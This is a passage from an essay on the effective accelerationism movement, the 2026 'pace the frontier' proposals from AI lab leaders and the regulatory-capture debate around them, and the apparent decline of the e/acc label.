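Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. He began with hopes that any accelerationist could share, such as curing most major diseases within five to ten years and creating "a world of abundance". He then turned to the risks. Sam Altman replied that he agreed and would also give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Reece (2026) wrote in *Pacing the frontier*, "Dario and Sam don't agree on very much. This feels big." Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed the call.

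Musk's support for pacing was less surprising than Altman's, because Musk had signed the pause letter and Altman had been the accelerationists' hero in November 2023. Anyone who called supporters of pacing "doomers" now had to include Altman.

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that someone who wants advanced AI as soon as possible should still accept some delay if it prevents an accident or a public backlash that would stop development for much longer. It sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about how people who rush make mistakes that lose them more time than they saved.

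Amodei added a plan for legislation at the end of November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the plan, which included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Axios reported in December that Sacks, who still advised Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

Verdon had already made this charge in December 2023, when he told Fridman that e/acc had wanted to expose proposals that might help the leading AI companies capture their regulators, and that "doomer-ism" might be useful for that purpose. The charge fit the pause letter badly, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for that pause. It is more plausible against Amodei, who runs one of the large companies that such rules could protect. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the labs might be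 sincere, but pointed out that a slower pace would also give them time to deal with the "overhangs" that rapid progress had left.

O'Callahan (2026) had answered the same charge in July, in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He had signed the employees' letter because he agreed with it, and he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if people inside the labs really were this worried. He may be right about the signatories, but sincere people can support a law that mostly benefits large companies, so the law's details matter more than anyone's motives. A testing requirement that applied to every startup would favor Anthropic, whereas a speed limit on self-improving AI would mainly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals.

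Amodei, whom Sacks was attacking, had also not endorsed the 2023 letter and opposed a general pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagreed and wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible, to allow time for a deal with China.

### What happened to the label?

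By 2026, people who had watched e/acc spread were asking where it had gone. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a LessWrong post, puts the movement's peak in the summer of 2024 and describes it as now "for the most part, dead", with hardly any mention on Twitter or popular tech podcasts. The peak date is an impression unsupported by figures, but if it is roughly right, the movement kept growing for more than a year after the pause letter and started to shrink before the later calls.

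The author blamed e/acc's decline on its success. Being e/acc had once set people apart because they believed in AI before everyone else did, but that distinction disappeared when AI became ordinary. Meanwhile, students worried about finding jobs, and startup founders worried that anyone could copy their products. One reader thought politics had completed the decline. In this reader's view, e/acc had tied itself to Trump's movement and had little left to demand after getting much of what it wanted, a tech industry free to build.

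In another post, *what is up with e acc*, a LessWrong user suspected that the movement "barely exists". Documentary makers and journalists need someone to speak against AI safety advocates, and Beff Jezos is more colorful than an engineer who has never thought much about the risks. The recent film *The AI Doc* had given him perhaps more screen time than any other optimist. Commenters recalled large e/acc meetups in London that had since stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. One commenter thought the movement had faded because its members had nothing to do but post.

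Others disagreed. An e/acc supporter wrote that many people on X still shared its values without always using the name, and another commenter thought plenty of people in tech would qualify if asked about their views. LessWrong is a poor place to count e/acc supporters, since the movement has made jokes about its users from the beginning. Andreessen's firm also still took the founders seriously. In 2026 its cryptocurrency podcast hosted a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin on whether to push AI forward as fast as possible or to steer it (a16z crypto, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*).

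Access to the White House did not make accelerationists popular either. In *Failing the Future* (April 2026), Leicht wrote that they were slowly losing ground in Washington. He thought the administration had achieved little more than a draw on domestic AI policy, and that the industry's political spending was meant to frighten politicians but had made them defiant. He advised accelerationists to moderate before the 2028 presidential primaries.

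Prominent calls to slow AI in October 2025 and the summer of 2026 apparently did not revive the e/acc label, so such a call is not enough by itself to produce a surge of accelerationism. These later cases are a limited guide to 2023, however, because a call can only speed up the growth of a movement that is already growing. In March 2023 e/acc was new, funny and gaining famous sympathizers. By the time of the later calls, the best-known of them had found other ways to get what they wanted.
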